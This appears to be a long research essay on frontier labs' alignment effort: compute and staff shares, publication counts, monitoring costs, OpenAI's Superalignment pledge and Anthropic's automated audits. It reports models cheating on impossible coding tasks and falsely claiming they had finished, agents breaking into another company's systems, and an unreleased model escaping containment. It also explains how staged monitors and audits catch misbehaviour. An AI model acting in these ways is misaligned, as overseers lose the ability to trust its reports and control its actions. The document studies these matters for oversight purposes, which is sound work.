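Alignment research also includes questions with no agreed measure of success, such as whether a set of experiments is enough to trust a new model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automating work on such questions could go badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. They worry about convincing safety assessments that contain errors nobody notices.

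Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's, partly because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and produce more research than people can read carefully. Current models already misreport their work. The researchers cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished its task.

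Even correct studies can lead to a false conclusion if they share a hidden assumption. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is not scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. Agents that share the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too.

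In most sciences, later experiments would expose such a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't safely rely on this, because the mistake could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model. This is less of a problem for capability researchers, who can usually measure what they want to improve and try again.

Chen and colleagues accept the argument for problems of this kind and claim success only where benchmarks exist. Anthropic hopes to go further by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge less well-defined research. However, calculating a PGR requires correct answers to compare against, so it can't show whether the method worked on a question that nobody can answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects completed after their training data ends, where the results are known, or on tasks that only experts can judge.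 Either test would provide some evidence, but wouldn't settle how well agents do on problems that no expert can judge.

### Whether capability gains more from the same agents

An agent that can propose training methods, write code and interpret results can also help make models more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. Their own experiments were quick, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so testing a single correction could take many long runs. Pachocki also doubts that help from AI will let alignment keep pace.

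A laboratory can respond by giving alignment more of its agents and GPUs, which would help with any problem where more attempts lead to better methods. Barak made a broader version of this argument in March 2026. He calls for ways to "productively scale up compute" for work on following users' intent, honesty, monitoring and aligning multi-agent systems, and does not think progress depends on one clever idea. He expects this to take repeated rounds of experiments, in which AI will help but won't be a "magic bullet".

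Barak also rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough for laboratories to leave the alignment problem to them and wait. Meanwhile, companies will keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including capability research. Soares would presumably add that extra compute does not shorten work that must be done in sequence.

The cost of agents is unlikely to be the main limit on automated research into failures that researchers can already measure. At $960 each, 10,000 searches like those of Chen and colleagues would cost about $10 million, not counting GPUs. To make good use of them, a laboratory would need thousands of trustworthy tests and would have to replace tests as they became too easy for newer models.

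## Measured shares of compute, staff, publications and running costs

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Ten thousand automated searches, at about $10 million, would be a minor expense by comparison. Outsiders can estimate a laboratory's total computing capacity fairly well, but they mostly depend on the company to disclose how much goes to alignment, and the few published figures cover different things.

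### Total compute at five laboratories

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the AI industry, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and a chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second on paper counts as two of them. These are Epoch's estimates for December 2025:

| Laboratory | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
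| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five laboratories' computing power add up to about six million. Together, the laboratories probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

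OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed the electrical power of its data centres over several years, and it reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI added roughly the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and accounts for the power each kind draws. It also gives a second estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which is 6% below the estimate based on power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

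The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, three-quarters of OpenAI's. That estimate may be biased because it comes from a competitor, and it is hard to square with Anthropic's reported 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because many of its chips are Amazon and Google designs. The reported bill seems about right, since Anthropic's draft prospectus put compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion for 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

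Google and Meta own far more AI chips than their laboratories use, so it is difficult to decide which chips to count as the laboratory's. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies but also serves DeepMind's Gemini model to business customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI guesses that each laboratory gets roughly half of its parent company's compute.

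If a company's total compute is uncertain, so is the share that goes to alignment. Suppose an outsider knew that exactly 50,000 H100-equivalents at Anthropic were doing alignment work in December 2025. That would be 2.9% of the company's compute if the total were at the top of Epoch's interval, and 5.9% if it were at the bottom.

### How little of it a final training run uses

Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training runs of released models. Other laboratories show the same pattern.

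A single large training run would also take up only a small share of Anthropic's compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of its 2026 models took, needs roughly 64 million GPU-hours at the speed that Tice and colleagues reported. Using all the capacity in Epoch's median estimate, Anthropic could have finished such a run in a little over two days, with about 0.6% of the compute available in a year. Failed runs and experiments add to this, and presumably use most of the research compute.

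The share of a final training run that goes to alignment, like the 1.8% for InstructGPT, is a poor guide to a laboratory's overall alignment effort. If final runs take a tenth of research compute and alignment training takes 2% of each final run, a laboratory can double its alignment training with another 0.2% of its research compute. Doubling its alignment experiments as well would take much more compute.

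### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026, which gave outsiders their best view so far of what a large laboratory spends. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to divide the company's compute bill:

| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
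| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

Tom's Hardware estimated the last two rows because Anthropic treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose the split between training, research and serving. The last row also includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, so not all of it is research.

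The draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. About 80 of the draft's 261 main pages dealt with risks, compared with 48 on the business itself.

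In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi discusses the public version of the filing and thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus may be a poor guide to that willingness, since it is meant to persuade people to buy shares. But it would have been a good place to publish a safety budget, because companies are liable for what they tell investors.

Research compute grew almost fivefold in a year, according to the Tom's Hardware estimate in the last row of the table. A safety team's compute would have had to grow as fast to keep its share. If the team had only tripled its compute over that period, its share would have fallen by about two-fifths.

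### One week of safety compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute during the week of 13 to 20 July. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%. The safety category included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

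Safety's share is 12% of the agents' work but 6% of research compute overall. If the total includes the agents' work, that work can make up at most half of it, because 12% of one half is already 6%. If agents accounted for a quarter of research compute, safety's share of the other three-quarters would be 4%. Large training runs probably explain much of the difference, because they take a great deal of compute and mostly serve capability, while safety research, as Anthropic points out, usually needs less.

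Anthropic describes its figures as conservative. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that compute was counted as capability when it advanced safety and capability equally. If a tenth of research compute fell into this group, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. But the rule may also overstate the safety share, because a project that mainly served safety and also made the model more capable presumably counted entirely as safety.

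A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose research uses 100 units of compute, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. When that run ends, and before another replaces it, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% with no increase in safety work. Anthropic says it will publish these measurements regularly. If the definitions stay fixed, the series would show the direction of change even to people who disagree about what counts as safety.

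Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked the July figure. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such measurements, which could make the share closer to an audited number. It acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that the industry has no standard method for measuring this yet.

Even a small share of a budget this large pays for a lot of research. If the July week was typical and the $5.93 billion is roughly the cost of research compute, 6% comes to about $360 million in half a year. That would pay for more than 350,000 agent searches like those of Chen and colleagues, excluding the cost of the GPUs that train the models.

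As a rough conversion into chips, two-thirds of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is about 785,000 H100-equivalents, and 6% of that is about 47,000. (The July figure was probably higher, because the company kept adding chips.) In one week, 47,000 chips provide 7.9 million GPU-hours, enough to pretrain nearly 400 models like those of O'Brien and colleagues. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all 47,000 chips for eight weeks. Anthropic could therefore easily repeat most published alignment experiments, including on larger models. But training a model the size of its released ones on each of four versions of the pretraining data would use well over half of a year's safety compute.

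### Counting staff

The compute share leaves out people, and some safety research depends more on expertise than on chips. A staff count would include them, but the public numbers are poor. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. In November it announced a transfer of more than 100 people, or about 2% of that workforce.

That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many employees already did such work. If 50 did, the transfer of 100 people tripled the group, and if 1,000 did, it increased the group by a tenth. The total of 5,300 also includes people in sales, law and finance. If 2,000 employees were researchers and engineers, the transfer would equal 5% of them.

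Staff shares and spending shares can also differ widely at the same company. Anthropic spent at least $1.1 million per employee on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If researchers' pay over those six months came to $1 billion, and safety had a fifth of the researchers and 6% of the compute, it would receive about $560 million of the $6.9 billion in combined spending, or 8%.

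Better reporting could narrow the gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could publish, including how researchers divide their time and what fraction of research spending goes to capital. Time records would capture the work of someone who spends two days a week on safety, whereas a count of team members either omits that person or counts them in full. The capital fraction would show how much a staff count leaves out, because the more a laboratory spends on chips relative to salaries, the harder it is to judge its priorities from staff numbers.

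Agents make headcounts even less informative, because a safety team of 20 with thousands of agents may get more done than a team of 100 with few. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform, almost six for every employee. For the same month, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which on Epoch AI's scale means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The 12% share of agents' compute is the closest equivalent to a staff share for agents.

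### Counting publications

Outsiders can also count what laboratories publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 entries from DeepMind's index of papers, which starts in 2023. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share of its publications changed over time.

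The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. He also suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams started to publish more.

The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, and OpenAI averaged only six. If half of Anthropic's posts in one year were about safety, the 90% interval for that year alone would run from roughly 30% to 70%. The fitted curves also use data from neighbouring years, which narrows the intervals, but Finke notes that the companies' intervals still overlap or nearly do.

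Readers of Finke's forum post found more serious problems. One reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate site for alignment research, the only place where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. This omission could explain some or all of the apparent decline, depending on when researchers began posting there instead. Finke said he would need to make a second version that included those posts.

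Another commenter said DeepMind may look worse than it is because it does much more scientific research outside language models than the other two and can publish that work freely, so safety makes up a smaller share of its publications. The same commenter doubted that public data could answer the question at all, because laboratories rarely publish research that would help competitors improve their best models. Safety research has no such restriction, and some of it is good publicity.

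Publication counts can badly distort safety's share of research when a laboratory publishes safety work at a different rate from its other work. For example, a hypothetical laboratory runs 100 projects a year, 10 of them on safety. In the first year it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 5 of the other 90, so safety makes up 62% of its publications. The next year it again publishes 8 safety projects but 15 of the others, perhaps to promote a product, and safety's share of publications falls to 35%, even though safety is still 10% of its projects.

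Finke himself considers the equal weighting of all publications the biggest fault, because a two-page announcement counts as much as a year's work by 30 people. He suggests using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors. This would help with the weighting but would not account for the unpublished work. One reader rejected the exercise for a different reason, arguing that none of these companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction, so how much they publish makes no difference. Counting publications cannot test this claim about the quality of the research.

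These flaws make the count weak evidence about effort. Selective publication probably inflates the count at every company, while the missing site lowers Anthropic's. The trends are also unreliable, because either error can change from year to year.

### The running cost of monitoring

The compute used for monitoring is easier to measure than the compute used for research, because monitoring runs alongside work whose compute the laboratory already records. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute a model uses to produce its output.

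If a reinforcement learning run spends 70% of its compute on generating answers and 30% on updates, a 20% overhead on generation adds 14% to the run's total compute. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work.

OpenAI's monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, it also covers every other use with tools. Previously the company concentrated on the uses and training runs it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what fraction of its total compute the new system covers.

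The total compute needed for monitoring could be modest or very large, because the fraction of the fleet doing monitored inference is unknown. If a tenth of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 were doing monitored inference, the monitors would need about 35,000 H100-equivalents. At 40%, they would need 139,000, about three times the rough figure of 47,000 for Anthropic's safety research. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, since it comes from internal research.

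OpenAI's 20% covers monitoring of certain work, while Anthropic's 6% mainly covers research, so the figures can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic also monitors its agents. An automated system checks each action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or upwards of 21,000. A second system reviews records afterwards and passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to people, Business Today reports. If each case took two hours to review, two or three full-time employees could handle them all. Nearly all the cost of monitoring at this scale is compute, so a staff count would miss nearly all of it.

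OpenAI also had costs that an overhead figure doesn't include. It moved research onto more isolated systems, which it says "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amount. A delay of a few weeks can cost a laboratory more than the monitoring does, but it doesn't appear in any budget as spending on safety.

### When a lower overhead is good news

An overhead of 20% gives a laboratory a strong reason to find a cheaper method. If it later reports 5%, it may have improved its methods, though a critic might conclude that it has started to cut corners. A simple model of the cost shows how better methods could lower the overhead.

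OpenAI's monitoring works in stages, with cheap checks on everything and expensive ones only on what looks suspicious. The overhead of such a system is

$$h = a + f\,b,$$

where a is the cost of the cheap check, f is the fraction of the work that goes on to closer examination, and b is what that examination costs relative to the work examined. With invented values of a = 2%, f = 6% and b = 3, the overhead is 20%. If a more accurate first check passes on only 1% of the work, the overhead falls to 5%. The monitors can catch just as much as before, because the other 5% of the work was harmless and no longer wastes the expensive examiner's time.

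The laboratory could reach the same 5% by setting the old check to ignore all but the most suspicious cases, but the monitors would then miss more misbehaviour. Because the overhead is the same either way, it can't show which change the laboratory made. An evaluator could find out by planting known examples of misbehaviour in the monitored work and measuring how many the system catches before and after the change.

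The percentage can also fall because the monitored model has grown. If a monitor stays the same size while the model it watches becomes twice as expensive to run, the monitor's relative cost halves. This is a real saving only if the monitor can still interpret what the larger model is doing. OpenAI expects its models to take over most of its security work, so that its safeguards grow with the capabilities they guard against. Under that plan, the monitors would also become more expensive, so the overhead might not fall.

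The total compute used for monitoring can rise while the percentage overhead falls. If the overhead falls from 20% to 5% and the laboratory monitors eight times as much work, monitoring uses twice as much compute as before. If a laboratory published its overhead together with the amount of work covered and the share of planted misbehaviour caught, outsiders could tell a more efficient safeguard from a weaker one.

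## Proposed shares, company pledges and what was delivered

In 2023, a group of 25 researchers called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, and OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had at the time. Both shares are much higher than Anthropic's figure of 6%, which doesn't establish how much of a laboratory's research compute should go to safety.

### The call for a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Most of the group were academics. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

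They argue that a company can make models more capable just by training bigger ones, whereas problems such as honesty, robustness and interpretability need dedicated research and perhaps breakthroughs. They do not expect better models to solve these problems automatically, but they think more research might well bring progress because comparatively few people have worked on many of them. By their estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, while investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year.

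Bengio and colleagues describe their proposed third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That is a judgement about priorities, and they don't estimate how much research the problems would take. Besides alignment, the third includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias and helping society withstand misuse, so a company could meet the target while spending little on alignment.

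If 6% is typical for Anthropic, giving safety a third of compute would increase its share more than fivefold. With a third, safety would have received roughly $2 billion of compute in the first half of 2026 instead of $360 million.

An economist's model gives a rough idea of how much this would slow capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. Giving safety research a third of the research compute would raise its share to about 18% of the total. If the increase came entirely from capability research, which would fall to about 37%, that research would run at √(36.7/50), or 86%, of its former pace.

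Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts, with compute doubling every six months. By Gan's formulas, the change would stretch those 18 months to just under 20, in exchange for nearly four times as much safety research. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so even this short delay could take away much of a company's lead if it made the change alone.

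### Objections to a fixed share

Extra compute only helps if researchers have a good use for it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require companies to use some percentage of their compute for outside customers and another for safety research, ideally done in the open. But it notes that only some safety research needs large amounts of compute. A third of Anthropic's research compute at the end of 2025 would have been roughly 260,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 500 per safety researcher if the company had 500 of them. Automated researchers could use that much compute, but so far they have mostly shown that they can work on failures with a clear score.

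A fixed share also gives companies a reason to relabel their work. If a tenth of Anthropic's research compute serves safety and capability equally, counting it all as safety instead of capability would raise the safety share from 6% to 16% without any change in the research. Gan points out that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

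Companies also differ in how much safety research they need to do. A laboratory about to train the world's most capable model has more to find out than a company adapting last year's open model to translate manuals. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional rule instead, under which companies would have incentives to move resources only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. The resources could go to making that research safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

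A company's needs may also change over time. In Gan's model, it is better to spend more on safety early, because knowledge gained early lowers the risk for longer and because customers lose less when models are still weak. Gan assumes that progress in safety research depends on its share of compute. If it depends on the absolute amount instead, a constant share leaves most of the work until late. For example, if compute doubles every six months and safety gets a constant 5% for 18 months, 14% of the total safety compute is used in the first six months and 57% in the last six.

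In Gan's simulations, committing to a constant share still sacrifices little unless safety research also advances capability. Spending more on safety early, at customers' expense, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These numbers depend on assumed risks, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting outcomes. In the model, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers once more than about 64% of compute spending goes to purposes other than serving paying customers. Based on Anthropic's accounts, its share was at least 73%.

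Besides the one-third spending target, Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to show that their systems were safe and to commit in advance to specific measures if a model acquired certain dangerous abilities. These requirements would still apply if a company met the target but spent the money badly.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a great deal of compute to scale up that researcher's work.

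OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Because of the words "secured to date", the promised amount would not grow with the company. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 102,500 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that is 20,500. If OpenAI had set those chips aside permanently, their share of its capacity would have shrunk quickly:

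| Date | OpenAI's capacity (H100-equivalents) | Share of 20,500 chips |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 102,500 | 20% |
| End of 2024 | 384,000–506,000 | 4–5% |
| End of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |
| End of 2026, if capacity triples | 5.2 million | 0.4% |

The reserve may have been even smaller, because OpenAI presumably had fewer chips in July 2023 than in December. It would have been larger if "secured" also covered chips it had ordered but not yet received.

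The promise was easy to mistake for a bigger one. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be read to include everything the company would buy by 2027. A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times the amount in the table.

The phrase "over the next four years" was unclear too. It could mean that OpenAI would use a fifth of its July 2023 capacity for alignment throughout the four years, or that the work would add up to 20% by the end, for example at 5% a year. With the capacity in the table, the first reading means running 20,500 chips for four years, and the second means running about 5,100.

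### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it would reassign them. Leike, the main named witness, then wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage.

A few days later, Kahn (2024) gave a fuller account in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing about six people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

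According to these sources, OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects, but executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. The team published the experiments by Burns and colleagues on weak supervisors, but one source said the lack of compute prevented more ambitious work.

Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board, which included Sutskever, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, whom the company soon rehired. Another said it had existed from the start. One source also said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it might even have meant 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

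OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike's criticism. They thanked him and described an approach based on closely testing models in development, with less emphasis on theoretical work about future models.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that, according to four people who worked on the team or closely with it, the team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI denies that it kept better hardware for profitable work, but the quoted passage contains no reply from the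 company to the 1–2% figure.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the promised 20% because they are shares of different totals. If OpenAI's compute tripled between July 2023 and May 2024, 1–2% of the May total equals 3–6% of the July total. That is less than a third of what the team should have had if OpenAI owed it the full 20% throughout. If OpenAI owed it 5% a year, the team was roughly on schedule by May, at least before allowing for the older chips.

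Murati's reported answer makes the generous reading less plausible, since an executive who had planned on 5% a year would have had little reason to call the promise unrealistic. The two reports also agree, but they may share some sources, because the team was small and most of the people quoted in both were anonymous. The evidence that the team was short of compute is strong, but the exact percentage is less certain.

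### How OpenAI restated the promise

On 1 August 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. The article misreported the promise as "up to 20%". In a letter to US senators at about the same time, OpenAI said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company and was still upholding it.

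The original announcement supports part of this account. OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem, not to a specific team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". The Superalignment team's allocation alone therefore can't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because other teams could have been using compute for the same purpose.

OpenAI's original pledge was for work on aligning superintelligence. In the same announcement, OpenAI said this work would be separate from, and additional to, its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The 2024 wording could include both. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and used 2 to study the alignment of superintelligence and 8 to make its current products safer. It would have delivered 2 of the 20 promised units under the original wording and 10 under the new wording.

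OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting under either definition. The four years end in July 2027, so the company could in principle still supply any missing compute, and its larger fleet would make that much easier now. If the shortfall were a full year's use of the 20,500 chips, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have made it up in just over four days.

### Compute and staff moved in 2026

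Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it. thezvi quotes Altman as saying that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

Altman gave no number and did not say how much went to each. The split matters because monitoring can catch a misaligned model without making the next one better aligned. Pausing a training run also frees chips, so part of the shift may have taken little from OpenAI's other work and may have ended when training resumed. The company's monitoring overhead is also about 20%, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon joked about the coincidence with the words "superalignment achieved". The overhead is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

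OpenAI was losing safety staff at the same time. Its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers had left, according to an Axios report cited by The Next Web. Extra compute is less useful if the people who know how to use it are leaving. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify.

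On 30 November 2026, Anthropic instead announced a transfer of more than 100 people, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes the whole group as technical staff. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to the same kinds of work, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models.

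The announcement is more informative than a hiring plan because these people came from reinforcement learning and pretraining teams, which do much of the work that makes models more capable. Anthropic therefore probably gave up some capability research by moving them. But its pretraining specialists may have had less to do while the next training run was delayed. A better sign of lasting change would be if most of them were still in their new jobs several months after that run began.

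Neither company has said what share of its compute or staff now works on alignment as a result. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced any comparable share or transfer. thezvi writes that SpaceX doesn't have a safety team, but offers no evidence, and a company may do safety work without publishing figures.

### What would make a pledge checkable

A company can benefit from a pledge before spending anything on it. Leike told The New Yorker that the 20% promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, discusses an essay in which Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Researchers who choose an employer for this reason, like the public, need a way to check whether the company kept its promises.

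The statements from OpenAI and Anthropic leave out much of what anyone would need for this:

| Statement | Share of what | Period | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date", amount not given | Four years, no schedule | Alignment of superintelligence |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | Computing resources, amount not given | Several years | Safety across the company |
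| OpenAI, August 2026 | No share given | Not given | Alignment research and monitoring |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No share given | Not given | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |

A company pledging a share of its compute would have to say whether it means all its compute or only research compute, and whether the amount grows as the company adds more. It should also count computing power rather than chips. If a safety team gets 20% of the chips but they are half as fast as the rest, it has only 11% of the computing power. The researcher's complaint about OpenAI's oldest cluster shows that this could matter in practice.

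A compute pledge needs a schedule as well as an end date. If OpenAI's four-year promise had included quarterly minimums, its researchers could have cited them when executives refused their requests. Without those minimums, the company could always say that the compute would come later.

The definition of safety work is the hardest part to write. A company could report three categories: work mainly for safety, work mainly for capability, and work that serves both. Critics could disagree about how to divide the third category while using the same figures. The company would also have to keep the definitions fixed, or recalculate earlier years' figures when it changed them, so that a wider definition did not look like an increase in effort.

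Someone outside the company then has to check the records. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators in its offices. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could speak directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that made it look bad. Altman said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

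Such evaluators would be well placed to judge whether a project really served safety, which hardware records alone can't show. But a risk team may not see how managers divide the company's compute. To check a promise like the one OpenAI made in 2023, evaluators would need quarterly budgets, records of what each team used, and the requests that executives turned down.

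## Alignment scores of released models beside their capability scores

Models' behaviour is a more direct test of whether alignment is keeping up than a company's record on its promises about compute and staff, because a company could keep every promise and still release a badly behaved model. Anthropic measures behaviour largely with automated audits, in which one model holds thousands of test conversations with the model under study and another model rates them.

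### How an automated audit works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one of these audits in detail. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.)

The audit starts from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. In some, a user asks for help with something harmful. Others give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and some are routine work.

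An investigator model then acts out a scenario with the target model. It can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent tool results, and insert earlier turns in which the target seems to have misbehaved. It can also rewind a conversation and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the target uses real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with a copy of Anthropic's internal code.

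Each model goes through about 4,100 sessions. For Mythos 5.1, the investigators were the older Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it trained only to be helpful. Mythos 5 was also the judge, and scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions, each with a maximum of 10. The broadest dimension, "misaligned behavior", covers both cooperation with misuse and harmful things the model does unprompted. The published figure is the average over all sessions, and lower is better.

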